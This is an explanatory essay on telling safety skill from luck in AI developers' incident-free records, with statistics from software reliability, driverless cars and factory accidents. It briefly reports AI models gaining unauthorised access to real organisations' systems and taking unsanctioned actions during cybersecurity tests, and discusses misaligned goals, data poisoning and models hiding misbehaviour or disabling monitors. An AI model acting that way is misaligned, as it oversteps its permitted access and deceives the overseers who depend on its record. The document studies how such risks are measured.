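# Telling Safety Skill from Luck in AI Developers' Incident-Free Records

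## What an incident-free record is and what can explain it

An incident-free record, or *clean record*, is a period in which nobody knows of a serious incident at a particular AI developer. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train large AI models, use them in-house and sell access to them. In a serious incident, a model might help somebody make a biological weapon, or break into computer systems that nobody asked it to touch. When a company has run such models for a year or two with no known serious incident, people tend to credit its safety work. Whether the record justifies that credit is an old statistical question. Investors ask it about a fund manager with a run of good years, engineers about a pump that has yet to fail, insurers about a driver without claims, and hospitals about a surgeon whose patients have all lived. In each case, poor practice can also produce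 a good record, at least for a while.

### Counting incidents

A *serious incident* is an event in which an AI system causes, or directly contributes to, severe harm or a major loss of control. An AI agent (a system that carries out many steps on its own) that shut down a hospital's network would be one. The industry has had hundreds of incidents, a few dozen or none, depending on the threshold, so any count has to state its threshold exactly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites a tracking project that counted 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them the work of malicious actors. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, uses a narrower test. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. The agent did not take effective steps to disable monitors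 or erase the evidence from its logs in any of the 44.

*Exposure* is the amount of activity in which an incident could have happened, such as developer-years, agent-hours or, for self-driving cars, miles driven. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates why it matters whether an incident could have happened. The company scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three cases of a model gaining unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. After a fourth case turned up, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe. Four cases in 481 million transcripts is less than 0.01 per million, some 2,500 times lower than the first search's rate of about 21 per million. But the first pass of the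 wider search flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and a model with no connection can hardly break into anything over the internet, so most of the 481 million transcripts were probably not exposure to this kind of incident.

The *incident rate*, written λ, is the expected number of serious incidents per unit of exposure. We can't observe λ directly, so we estimate it from a count of incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a count for a milder kind of event. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The observed rate is 0.21 per run, but with so few runs, a true rate from about 0.11 to 0.35 would fit the result reasonably well.

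### Skill, luck and the language of tests

An example with invented numbers illustrates the other terms. Suppose the developers in some industry average 0.3 serious incidents a year each. This is the *base rate*, the average incident rate in the group of developers we compare a company with. One of these developers, Alder, has a true rate of 0.15 a year and goes ten years without an incident.

*Safety skill* is the part of a low incident rate that is due to the developer's own practices, at a given exposure and model capability. *Luck* is the difference between the number of incidents that happened and the number expected at the true rate. An average developer would have expected three incidents over the decade, and Alder should have expected 1.5. If Alder runs the same sort of models as its rivals, just as widely, and owes its lower rate to better testing, then its skill prevented 1.5 incidents,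 or 0.15 a year. Alder had no incidents, so the rest of the difference, another 1.5, was luck. Someone who knows only that Alder had no incidents cannot tell how much was skill and how much was luck.

An outsider does not know Alder's true incident rate and has to reason from probabilities. If incidents occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none is $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the expected number. The chance of ten years without an incident is then $e^{-1.5}$, about 22%, for a developer as safe as Alder, and $e^{-3}$, about 5%, for an average one. The *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the observed record under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another, is about 4.5 in favour of "twice as safe as average" over "average".

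Statisticians often treat this as a hypothesis test. The *null hypothesis* is the assumption they try to reject, in this case that Alder has the same incident rate as everybody else. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Because no count is lower than zero, Alder's p-value is the 5% above. *Power* is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. If a regulator calls a developer safer than average only after ten years without an incident, a developer that is twice as safe will pass 22% of the time. The test therefore has 22% power and misses nearly four in five such developers.

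### Five explanations of a clean record

Developers would like good practice to be the explanation, and it may be. A company tests its models before release, monitors them afterwards and fixes the problems it finds, which lowers the incident rate. But a safeguard can prevent incidents only while it is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes eleven months, ending in April 2026, in which Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not cover contractor traffic. If those chats caused no harm, the filters cannot be the reason, but the model's training to refuse or the contractors' harmless purposes might be.

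Chance can also produce an incident-free record. In the invented industry above, an average developer has a 74% chance of getting through any one year without an incident, and a developer with double the average incident rate has a 55% chance. So one would expect a single clean year from either developer.

An incident-free record can also result from little exposure, or from models too weak to do much damage. A company with few customers has few occasions for an incident, and a model that loses track of its task after an hour is unlikely to carry out a long and harmful plan. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied partly on model weakness. METR thought Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing misaligned reasoning (reasoning towards goals its developers did not intend) without this becoming obvious in Anthropic's tests, but considered this unlikely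 given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's "limited capabilities". Limited capabilities are a good reason to expect no disaster from Opus 4, but they don't show that anyone's safety practices are good, and the reason will no longer apply when models improve.

Incidents may also have happened without anyone detecting or disclosing them. *Visibility* is the probability that someone both detects and discloses an incident when it occurs. The fourth break-in in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests happened in January 2026, but the company's first scan missed the relevant transcripts. Anthropic found them only in August, while assembling material to share with METR, so for about seven months the record was worse than anyone knew. A developer may also detect an incident and not disclose it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's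 Risk Report*, state that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. They add that the published review has no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. Even so, when a developer has these rights, readers see only what it allows to be published.

Finally, the developer may be running a rare, large risk that has not yet struck. A developer with a hypothetical 2% chance of a catastrophe each year and no other danger would have about an 82% chance of going ten years without an incident. Unlike in the case of chance, where the developer had fewer incidents than it should have expected, this record is about what the developer should have expected. Its expected harm may still be far greater than that of a company with a minor mishap every year.

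In practice, several of these explanations probably apply at once. A developer can have decent practices, models with modest capabilities, patchy monitoring and some luck.

### The argument that a clean record shows good practice

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) contains the clearest statement of this argument by a developer. The company had deployed its earlier frontier models widely, including in relatively high-stakes uses. If any of them had been pursuing misaligned goals coherently, meaning consistently across many kinds of task, Anthropic would probably have seen warning signs, but it saw none. It concluded that its ordinary development process "tends to produce models that lack dangerous coherent misaligned goals", and that Claude Opus 4.6, which resembled its predecessor Opus 4.5 in training and capability, was very unlikely to have such goals.

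Anthropic acknowledged that the argument cannot be applied in advance to all future models. It requires a predecessor that had similar training and was not dramatically less capable, and a good view of how people used that predecessor. Someone could change a model's goals by poisoning the training data, with nothing else altered. A misaligned model might also be cautious enough to do nothing suspicious for many months, which would make its good behaviour poor evidence, though Anthropic thought this very unlikely to happen without some intermediate failure giving a warning. Anthropic based its case on direct tests of the model as well as the record, and said that no single claim was sufficient.

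This is a likelihood ratio in words, and its strength depends on how likely an unsound model would be to produce warning signs. Suppose a sound model never produces any. If an unsound one has a 90% chance of producing them (an invented figure), then seeing none is ten times more probable with the sound model. If the chance is 50%, seeing none is only twice as probable. Anthropic has an advantage here because it argues from the absence of warning signs, not just of disasters. Warning signs, like *near misses* (events that could have become serious incidents but did not), should be more common than disasters under bad practice, so their absence is more informative. The argument also assumes that Anthropic would have noticed any warning signs, which an outsider can't easily check.

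Evidence of this type has been in the company's risk reports from the start. METR's 2025 review lists seven categories of public evidence behind the pilot report, including the observed behaviour of deployed models. Anthropic (2025) had left most of the post-deployment evidence about Opus 4 out of that pilot so that the analysis would apply to later models. The risk update that Anthropic (2026) issued in April has a heading called "Experience with prior models", and the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains a similar claim. By then the record had changed. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low" and attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. The increase is at least consistent with using the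 record as evidence, since a developer that lowers its estimate because no incidents have occurred should raise it when they do.

Outside reviewers use the same reasoning, with reservations. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was very low, and said that METR would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations". But METR did not take strong assurance from how Opus 4.5 had behaved, because it judged the changes in scale and training between the two models too significant. In 2025 it had recommended that Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents if it wanted to argue convincingly from "not finding any concerning incidents". Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026)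 also observed that much of Anthropic's confidence rested on continuity with earlier models, which might not last.

Finke asks when the parties to a treaty capping the computing power used for training might safely raise the cap, and is more sceptical than Anthropic. Finke counts an absence of AI incidents as "weak evidence" in favour of raising it. It can be unclear whether an incident is attributable to the AI system or to its user, owner or manufacturer, and somebody who wanted to keep the cap could stage incidents. Most important for Finke, safety under the cap may not carry over to development without it. Finke contradicts Anthropic less than it may seem, because Anthropic's argument works only between similar models and Finke is considering the case in which the next models would be unlike the last. The remaining disagreement is over how similar the models must be, and METR and Anthropic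 differed on that about two consecutive models from one company.

"Track record" can also refer to a developer's past decisions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reprints a reply to a critic in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expresses pride in the company's track record. Amodei supports this with a list of decisions that Amodei says hurt the company commercially, such as support for a Californian AI law and strong biological safeguards. Such a list is direct evidence about practice, good or bad, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

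### Why fund managers are a useful comparison

Mutual fund managers decide how to invest money pooled from many investors. There are a great many managers, their results in any one year depend heavily on market movements they don't control, and investors and journalists pay most attention to whoever has the best record. If 1,000 managers had no skill and each had an even chance of beating the market in a given year (invented figures again), about one would beat it ten years running, and everybody would want to copy that manager's methods. Economists have spent decades devising tests to distinguish lucky managers from skilled ones. AI developers also compete, their incident counts also depend partly on chance, and the company with the cleanest record has every reason to advertise it. The comparison is loose because there are far fewer frontier developers than funds, and because a fund produces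 a return every month, whereas a developer may have no serious incidents for years, which gives a statistician almost nothing to work with.

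## How much evidence one clean record carries

The formula for the chance of no incidents, $e^{-m}$, comes from cutting time into small pieces. Suppose a developer has serious incidents at a rate of λ a year. Divide $T$ years into $n$ intervals so short that each has room for at most one incident. The chance of an incident in any one interval is then about $\lambda T/n$, and if the intervals are independent, the chance that all of them pass without an incident is

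$$\left(1-\frac{\lambda T}{n}\right)^n \approx e^{-\lambda T},$$

with the approximation improving as $n$ grows. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, take the same step for programs such as flight controls, which may process ten inputs a second. If each input has a small chance $p$ of causing a failure and the program receives $K$ inputs an hour, it has a chance of about $e^{-Kpt}$ of running for $t$ hours without failing.

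A changing incident rate has little effect on this formula's accuracy, because only the total expected number of incidents matters. Dependence between incidents is a bigger problem. If incidents cluster, more periods have none at the same average rate, so a clean record is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

### A careful and a careless developer

Take two invented developers. The careful one has 0.01 serious incidents a year and the careless one has 0.1. Over four years, which is about how long ChatGPT has been public, the careful developer has a 96% chance of a clean record and the careless one has a 67% chance. The likelihood ratio is

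$$\frac{e^{-0.01\times 4}}{e^{-0.1\times 4}} = e^{0.09\times 4} \approx 1.4.$$

Someone who first thought the two possibilities equally likely would now give a 59% chance that the developer is careful. To reach a ratio of 20, the clean record would have to last about 33 years ($\ln 20/0.09$).

A tenfold difference in safety is hard to detect here because the exponent contains the difference between the two rates, 0.09, not their quotient. Even a developer that could never have an incident would have a ratio of only 1.5 after four years. If the careless developer instead had one incident a year, the safer developer's ratio would be about 52. A short clean record is therefore decent evidence that a developer is not reckless, but very poor evidence that it is excellent.

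### The rule of three

The likelihood ratio requires two rates chosen in advance. Without them, we can still work out which rates are consistent with the record. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) gives doctors a simple rule for this. If none of $n$ patients has a certain complication, we can be 95% confident that its risk is at most $3/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) derives the rule by finding the largest risk at which a series with no complications would still have a 5% chance, which means solving $(1-\text{risk})^n = 0.05$. For more than about 30 patients, the solution is close to $3/n$ because $e^{-3}$ is about 5%.

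For a rate over time, the same reasoning gives a 95% upper bound of $3/T$ incidents a year after $T$ clean years. After four clean years, the bound is 0.75 a year, seven and a half times the rate of the careless developer above. Lowering it to 0.1 a year takes 30 clean years, and lowering it to 0.01 takes 300. A clean record starts to be serious evidence against a given rate once it is long enough that a developer with that rate would have expected about three incidents.

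Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series reported the complication that surgeons feared most, an injury to a major blood vessel that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on its rate still ranged from 0.4% to 12%. A bound of 12% corresponds to a series of about 25 patients, so a surgeon with that record could not rule out causing such an injury in about one patient in eight. Eypasch adds that a higher bound for a smaller series does not mean that the true risk is higher. Likewise, a young AI company will have a loose bound because its record is short, which is no reason to think it more dangerous than an older rival.

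The bound is also a poor estimate of the incident rate. At 0.75 incidents a year, we would expect three in the four years that had none. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such bounds to be conservative may backfire in later calculations. They prefer to start from whatever else is known about the risk, which for AI developers means a base rate.

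### Clean tests and single failures

Much of the evidence about AI models comes from tests, and the arithmetic is the same with prompts in place of years. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works it out for red-team evaluations, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. Suppose the model does so on either a fraction $p$ of prompts or a smaller fraction $rp$. Kaur mostly sets $r$ to 0.5, because a halving is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. A clean result on $n$ independent prompts then favours the lower rate by a factor of $F$ if

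$$n \approx \frac{\ln F}{p(1-r)}.$$

At a harm rate of 1%, a tenfold shift in the odds takes 458 clean prompts, which AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 harmful prompts, can supply. The same shift takes about 46,000 prompts at 0.01% and about 460,000 at 0.001%, well beyond the 100,000 that Kaur treats as the feasible limit. A small test can also miss a fairly common fault. A model that produces harmful output on 0.1% of prompts has a 59% chance of producing none on AdvBench.

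The shift needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur imagines a regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator should want a hundredfold shift, which takes 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1% and about 92,000 at 0.01%. For the careful and careless developers above, the same shift would take 51 clean years.

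Kaur also derives the harm rate at which a clean result and a single observed failure carry equal evidence:

$$p^{\times} \approx \frac{\ln(1/r)}{2n(1-r)}.$$

For 520 prompts and $r = 0.5$, a clean result and one failure are equally strong evidence when the rate of harm is about 0.13%, or one in 750. Each then shifts the odds by a factor of 1.4, the clean result towards the safer hypothesis and the failure away from it. When the harm is rarer, the failure is stronger evidence than the clean result, and at 0.01% it is 26 times as strong, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

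When the harm is more common than one in 750, a clean result is stronger evidence than one failure, and Kaur uses this to answer people who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether. At a harm rate of 1%, the clean result carries 1.4 times the evidence of one failure. But at that rate, one failure is also evidence for the safer model. A model with a 1% harm rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, and a model with half that rate should fail two or three times, so one failure is fewer than we would expect from either. Kaur notes that a single failure starts to favor the safer model at twice the one-in-750 rate. A clean AdvBench result therefore outweighs a failure that favors the less safe model only for harm rates between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

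Serious incidents at AI developers are rare enough that a clean record usually carries less evidence than a single incident would. With the invented rates of 0.01 incidents a year for a careful developer and 0.1 for a careless one, a clean record would have to last about 13 years to carry as much evidence as one incident in the same period. Over four years, a clean record favours "careful" by 1.4 to one, whereas a single incident would favour "careless" by seven to one. A record with one incident would have to span nearly 26 years in total before the evidence returned to neutral.

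A clean result is stronger evidence when the test better separates safe models from unsafe ones, as well as when there is more exposure. In Kaur's illustrative example, a skilled attack campaign would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed campaign would then shift the odds ninefold towards safety, and it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of 0.1% to match that. If the campaign would also succeed 85% of the time against a safe model, even five failed campaigns would shift the odds by a factor of less than eight. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how much more often attackers would succeed against an unsafe model than a safe one, not just on how often they would succeed.

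### The odds of surviving as long again

Instead of asking about the rate, one might want to know how long the good run is likely to continue. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, answered this for software that has run for a time $x$ without failing. They assumed that failures come at a constant but unknown rate, and that the observer starts out ignorant, treating every possible rate as equally plausible. After the clean run, low rates have become more plausible than high ones. Averaging the chance of survival over all the rates gives

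$$P(\text{no failure for a further time } t) = \frac{x}{x+t}.$$

When $t$ equals $x$, this probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has even odds of surviving another 1,000. A developer with four clean years behind it would have an 80% chance of a clean fifth year, a 50% chance of four more clean years and a 29% chance of ten more. Aircraft makers want critical systems to run for something like a billion hours without failure, but an observer would need to have already seen a billion failure-free hours to give even odds of a billion more.

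The result depends heavily on representing ignorance by treating every incident rate as equally plausible. This is a strange assumption, because it makes a rate between 10 and 11 incidents a year as likely as one between 0 and 1. It also makes the forecast pessimistic. The formula gives a 50% chance of four more clean years, but even the careless developer in the invented case has a 67% chance. Littlewood and Strigini concede that their assumption is "rather unrealistic", though another common way of representing ignorance gives no usable forecast when there have been no failures.

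They then considered an observer with real prior beliefs who watches 1,000 failure-free hours and concludes that the software has even odds of lasting a million hours. In their worked examples, this observer had to believe the chance was nearly 50% before the test began, so the test added almost nothing. Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, consider the limit intrinsic because better statistics cannot make up for a shortage of evidence.

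In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish. They say that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. But as the number of clean trials grows, other doubts come to matter most, such as whether the test would have recognised a failure.

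*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a safety system, such as one that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, that handles 4,602 test demands without failing. One can then claim with 99% confidence that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, because a system with a failure rate of one in 1,000 would have only a 1% chance of passing all 4,602. The claim assumes that the testers notice every failure and that each kind of demand turns up in the test as often as in real use.

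By coincidence, Kaur's table contains the same figure. At a harm rate of one in 1,000, shifting the odds tenfold takes 4,602 clean prompts. The same data can support 99% confidence but a likelihood ratio of only ten because the ratio compares two systems. A system that fails once in 1,000 demands has a 1% chance of the clean run, and one that is twice as good still has only a 10% chance. The run is strong evidence against a failure rate of one in 1,000, but it doesn't show that the system is much better than that.

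Testing can support modest targets of this kind. Bishop and colleagues describe the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. The main protection software was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 was acceptable, partly because the plant could rely more on a simpler backup system. Regulators accepted the software based on the quality of its design and analysis, and extensive testing after the licence supported the weaker figure with high confidence. Supporting the original figure at 99% confidence would have taken about 46,000 demands without a failure.

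### Why a billion conversations are not a billion trials

Running many copies of a system at once accumulates exposure faster, so an AI developer might argue that its exposure is much greater than a few thousand demands or a few calendar years. Butler and Finelli consider a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy would run for more than a million years before failing, but with 10,000 copies the first failure would come after about 114 years. A popular chatbot can hold millions of conversations a day.

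Suppose a company has a billion conversations in four years without a serious incident (an invented figure). By the rule of three, the upper bound on its incident rate is three per billion conversations. At a billion conversations every four years, that is three incidents every four years, or 0.75 a year, which is the same bound we get from the four years alone. The number of conversations cancels out, so a larger number would not lower the bound on incidents per year. Counting conversations is still useful for comparing companies of different sizes, or for comparing a company with some known rate per conversation.

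Even three per billion is too optimistic as a rate per conversation, because most conversations are about things like recipes and homework and have no realistic way of becoming a serious incident. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts had the same problem. If one conversation in 100,000 (another invented figure) gave the model a real opportunity to do severe harm, the billion conversations would contain 10,000 relevant trials, and the bound would be three in 10,000 for each dangerous opportunity.

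Those trials are not independent either. Bishop and colleagues note that a conventional program that fails in certain circumstances will fail whenever those exact circumstances recur. By the same logic, if it has handled an input correctly once, we learn nothing more from repeating that input a thousand times. Language models are less predictable because they choose their words partly at random, but repeated trials of the same prompt still provide overlapping evidence. Kaur cites the documentation of Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic drew five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four of the prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. For one of the four, about half of the responses went wrong. The test's 1,640 responses therefore amounted to far fewer than 1,640 independent pieces of evidence.

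Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*. If trials come in groups of size $m$, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group, the effective number of trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, a test loses about 70% of its nominal size. Kaur cautions that this figure is only an approximation for clean results, although the direction of the effect is certain.

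The loss is far greater when the groups are large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the billion conversations consist of a million about each of 1,000 kinds of task, with a correlation of 0.01 between conversations about the same kind. The effective number is then about 100,000, and it stays there even if the company has ten times as many conversations about the same kinds of task. We learn more about those kinds from the extra conversations, but hardly anything about how the model will behave when people start using it for something new. The bound for new kinds of task is closer to three in 100,000 than to three in a billion.

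Deliberate attacks need to be counted separately from ordinary use. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a model 100 messages, each adapted to the last reply, has carried out one trial. A second independent trial would mean starting again with a different expert. Good behaviour with ordinary users gives no upper bound on how often skilled attackers succeed, unless there is reason to think the two groups make similar requests. A billion harmless conversations might include very few attempts by somebody who knows how to build a weapon.

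### Driverless cars and the miles they needed

Driverless cars are the best example of a technology that began with too little use to show whether it was safe and then accumulated a great deal. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that the cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate how reliably they avoided deaths and injuries. The fleets of the time would have needed decades, and sometimes centuries, to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before the public used them.

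The lower end of that range comes from the rule of three. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.1 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive roughly 270 million miles without a death to bring the 95% upper bound on its death rate down to the human average. If its true death rate were 20% below the human one, a test with 80% power would need more than ten billion miles to detect the difference.

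In the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a reliability researcher objects that this approach considers only a car's mileage, even though nobody would put a car on the road without prior grounds for confidence in it. The researcher and colleagues instead calculated how much the driving adds to that confidence, and found that strong claims were still hard to prove.

By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, enough to compare their crash record with that of human drivers. Waymo makes this comparison with people driving in the same areas, adjusting for the parts of each city where its cars go most. It had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury, or about 183 compared with an expected 1,024 or so for human drivers, and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed. Crashes with a serious injury or a death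 were 95% lower, at about three compared with an expected 58. With so few of these crashes, the true reduction is uncertain, but chance could not plausibly produce a gap that large. If the human rate is treated as exact, three crashes are compatible with a reduction of anything from about 85% to 99%.

Waymo needed fewer miles than the largest of Kalra and Paddock's figures partly because the difference between its crash rate and that of human drivers is so large, and a large difference can be detected in a smaller sample. Independent evidence also supports the direction of the result. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports a study covering about 50 million miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

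In three of its five cities, Waymo has had no serious-injury crashes in the comparison. It reports a 100% reduction for each, but the three clean records provide very different amounts of evidence. The table applies the formulas above to Waymo's mileages and human benchmarks.

| City | Miles driven (millions) | Human rate per million miles | Crashes expected at the human rate | Chance of none at the human rate | 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate per million miles |
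|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 10.1 | 0.004% | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 3.6 | 3% | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 1.9 | 15% | 0.35 |

Luck alone cannot explain the Los Angeles record. The Austin record just passes the usual 5% test. In Atlanta, a fleet no better than human drivers would have had about a one in seven chance of the same result, and the bound lies above the human rate. The Atlanta record alone therefore gives no good statistical grounds for saying that Waymo's cars cause fewer serious injuries there, though the records from the other cities make it likely.

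The sample is still too small to draw conclusions about some kinds of crash. Waymo had nine head-on collisions in which an airbag deployed, compared with an expected 13, and 19 secondary crashes (those that follow an earlier collision), compared with an expected 30. Waymo does not mark either difference as statistically significant. The comparison also leaves out some conditions, since the human benchmarks exclude freeways and none of the five cities has much snow. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, so the record is little evidence of how they would do elsewhere.

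The most important gap in Waymo's evidence concerns deaths. Its comparison combines them with serious injuries, and at the national rate human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the same 271 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes, the rule of three would put the upper bound on their death rate at about the human average, and one death would raise it well above that, so 271 million miles is about the minimum for judging deaths directly. It seems reasonable to expect that cars with 95% fewer serious-injury crashes also kill fewer people, but that is an inference from a more common harm to a rarer one.

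## Base rates and how far a clean record should shift them

An evaluator can estimate a developer's incident rate by starting with the average among similar developers and lowering it if the developer has a clean record. How far to lower it depends on how much the developers' true rates differ, a problem that statisticians worked on for factory accidents a century ago.

### Accident-prone or unlucky

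*An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings* (Greenwood and Yule, 1920) examined five weeks of accidents among 647 women who worked on high-explosive shells. Most of the women had no accidents, but a few had three or more. Greenwood and Yule wanted to know whether the women differed in their liability to accidents or only in their luck.

If every woman had the same accident rate, the number of accidents per woman would follow the *Poisson distribution*, in which the chance of exactly $k$ accidents is

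$$P(k)=\frac{e^{-m}m^k}{k!}$$

and $m$ is the expected number. For $k=0$ this is the familiar $e^{-m}$. The women had 301 accidents between them, so $m$ is 0.465. Treibergs (2011), in *Munitions Example*, compared the counts with this prediction and with a model in which each woman has her own rate.

| Accidents in five weeks | Women | Expected if all rates are equal | Expected if rates vary |
|---|---|---|---|
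| 0 | 447 | 406 | 443 |
| 1 | 132 | 189 | 139 |
| 2 | 42 | 44 | 44 |
| 3 or more | 26 | 8 | 21 |

Assuming that all the women had the same accident rate predicts too few with no accidents and far too few with three or more. If their rates were equal, the chance of a fit this poor would be well under one in a billion, according to Treibergs' test. Greenwood and Yule found the same pattern among machinists. In one group of 414, 296 had no accident in three months, compared with the 256 expected under equal rates.

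Luck alone does not explain the differences between the women's records. But even with equal rates, about 406 of them would have had clean records, so chance is enough to explain most of the 447 who did.

The counts can also be used to estimate how much the rates varied. In a Poisson distribution, the variance equals the mean. If people have different rates, the variance of the counts is the mean plus the variance of the rates. The shell workers' counts had a variance of 0.692, and subtracting the mean leaves about 0.227 for the variance of the rates. The standard deviation of the rates is therefore about 0.48, roughly as large as the average rate.

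### The gamma-Poisson model

To fit a model with varying rates, Greenwood and Yule had to assume some shape for the spread. They chose a curve that statisticians now call the gamma distribution,

$$g(\lambda)\propto \lambda^{a-1}e^{-b\lambda},$$

which has mean $a/b$ and variance $a/b^2$. They were open about having picked it for "practical convenience", since countless other skewed curves would also have met their requirements. A Poisson count whose rate follows a gamma distribution is the *gamma-Poisson model*. Bates and Neyman, in *Contributions to the Theory of Accident Proneness*, describe Poisson counts with rates that vary between people as the customary assumption since Greenwood and Yule.

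The gamma curve makes it easy to update an estimate. Suppose the incident rates in an industry follow it, and one developer has $k$ incidents in $t$ years. At a rate of λ, the probability of that record is proportional to $\lambda^k e^{-\lambda t}$. Multiplying this by the gamma curve gives

$$\lambda^{a+k-1}e^{-(b+t)\lambda},$$

which is another gamma curve, with $a+k$ in place of $a$ and $b+t$ in place of $b$. The new estimate of the developer's rate is therefore $(a+k)/(b+t)$, and after $t$ clean years it is

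$$\frac{a}{b+t}.$$

The group's experience counts as though the developer had already had $a$ incidents in $b$ years.

For the shell workers, $a$ is about 0.95 and $b$ is about 2.05 five-week periods. A woman with no accidents in one period should expect 0.95/3.05, or 0.31, accidents in the next, a third below the average of 0.465. A woman with three accidents should expect 1.3.

These estimates assume that the women differed from the start. Greenwood and Yule also considered the possibility that all the women started with the same rate and that having an accident changed a woman's later risk. They thought that both processes probably operated in real life, and a rough formula based on the second also fitted the shell workers fairly well. If accidents only make further accidents more likely, a woman who has had none is in the same position as on her first day and should expect the average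 0.465 again. The same counts can therefore support lowering the estimate for a woman with a clean record by one-third or not lowering it at all.

AI incidents might partly work this way. Once somebody publicises a way round one company's safeguards, other people can copy it, so one incident may lead to several more at the same company. A rival with no incidents might be just as vulnerable but not have had its first.

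### Two industries with the same average

In each of two hypothetical industries, developers average 0.1 serious incidents a year. The varied industry has $a$ = 0.5 and $b$ = 5, and the uniform one has $a$ = 5 and $b$ = 50.

| | Varied industry | Uniform industry |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Range covering the middle 80% of developers | 0.002 to 0.27 | 0.05 to 0.16 |
| Estimate after four clean years | 0.056 | 0.093 |
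| Estimate after one incident in four years | 0.167 | 0.111 |
| Clean years needed to halve the estimate | 5 | 50 |

A clean record is weak evidence about a developer's safety unless developers' incident rates really differ. Both industries have the same average rate, but four clean years cut the estimate by 44% in the varied industry and by only 7% in the uniform one. The varied industry contains many developers with very low rates, and a developer with a clean record is fairly likely to be one of them. In the uniform industry, hardly any developer is much safer than average, so a clean record is mostly luck.

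It is hard to tell whether an industry is varied or uniform from its developers' records. About 75% of developers in the varied industry would get through four years without an incident, compared with 68% in the uniform one. Among ten developers, that is an expected difference of less than one clean record. Greenwood and Yule could estimate the spread because they had data on hundreds of workers, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers.

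Even a rough base rate is much better than none. Starting from complete ignorance, Littlewood and Strigini derived even odds that a system will survive as long again as it already has. The gamma-Poisson model makes the same forecast when $a=1$ and $b=0$. After four clean years, it gives an expected rate of 0.25 incidents a year, more than four times the estimate for the varied industry. Most of that difference comes from what the observer knew about other developers.

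The gamma-Poisson model estimates a developer's incident rate but not the reason for it, so a low estimate may not reflect safety skill. Assessing skill would require comparing developers with similar models and uses, or adjusting for the differences.

### Drivers who made no claim

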